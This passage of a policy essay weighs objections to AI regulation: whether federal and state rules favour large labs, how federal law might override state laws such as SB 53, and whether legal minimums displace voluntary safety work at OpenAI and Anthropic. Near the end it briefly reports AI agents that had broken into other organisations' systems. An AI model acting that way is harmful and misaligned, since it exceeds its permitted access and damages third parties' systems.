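The charge that rules favour large firms fits the federal review better than the state laws. The state laws put most of the burden on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. By contrast, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the federal framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), though an official said many more companies were involved. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports fears that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Others told Nolan that escaping review could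 help open developers catch up. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, partly because they thought secrecy would entrench the leading labs.

The state laws may not last in their present form. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that Congress override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. SB 53 already gives way to federal law and to any federal contract that strictly conflicts with it, so a Pentagon contract could in principle displace part of it. If Congress removed the state rules without a similar replacement, companies that had learned how little the law required would be back to voluntary frameworks.

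The third objection is that law displaces voluntary effort, because a company that meets the legal minimum can say it has done enough. The disinformation code is the best evidence for this. The evidence from the AI labs so far points the other way. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework after publishing the one required by law, and in August it paused some of its internal work with Astra under rules that SB 53 does not require. Anthropic delayed training its next model in November, though no law required it to. However, both companies had unusual reasons for caution that autumn, including agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. The heaviest of the state duties also had not yet begun.
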